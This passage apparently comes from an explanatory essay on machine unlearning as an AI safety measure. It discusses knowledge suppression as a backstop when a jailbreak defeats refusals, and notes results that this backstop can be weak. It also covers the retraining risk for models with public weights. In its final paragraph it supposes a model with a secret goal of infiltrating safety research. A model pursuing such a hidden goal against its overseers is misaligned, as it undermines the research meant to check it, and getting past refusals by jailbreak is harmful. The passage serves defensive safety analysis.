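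Suppression of this kind can also back up ordinary refusals. If a jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request, a disturbance deeper in the network may still stop it from giving a useful answer. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that this second barrier can be weak, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model that had to forget two fictional authors. A developer who relies on it should test it with determined prompting as well as a benchmark.

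The developer of a model with public weights has to assume that someone will try retraining it. Even complete removal of the knowledge would not make such a model safe in every respect. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces would also prevent their legitimate uses.

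Removing knowledge would also help with a risk that comes from the model itself. *Bitter Lessons* gives the example of a model with a secret goal of infiltrating safety research. If the model didn't know where researchers discuss their work or what their test environments look like, it could do less damage. A developer could use this ignorance as part of an argument that the model is safe, but only with good evidence that the knowledge is missing from the weights.
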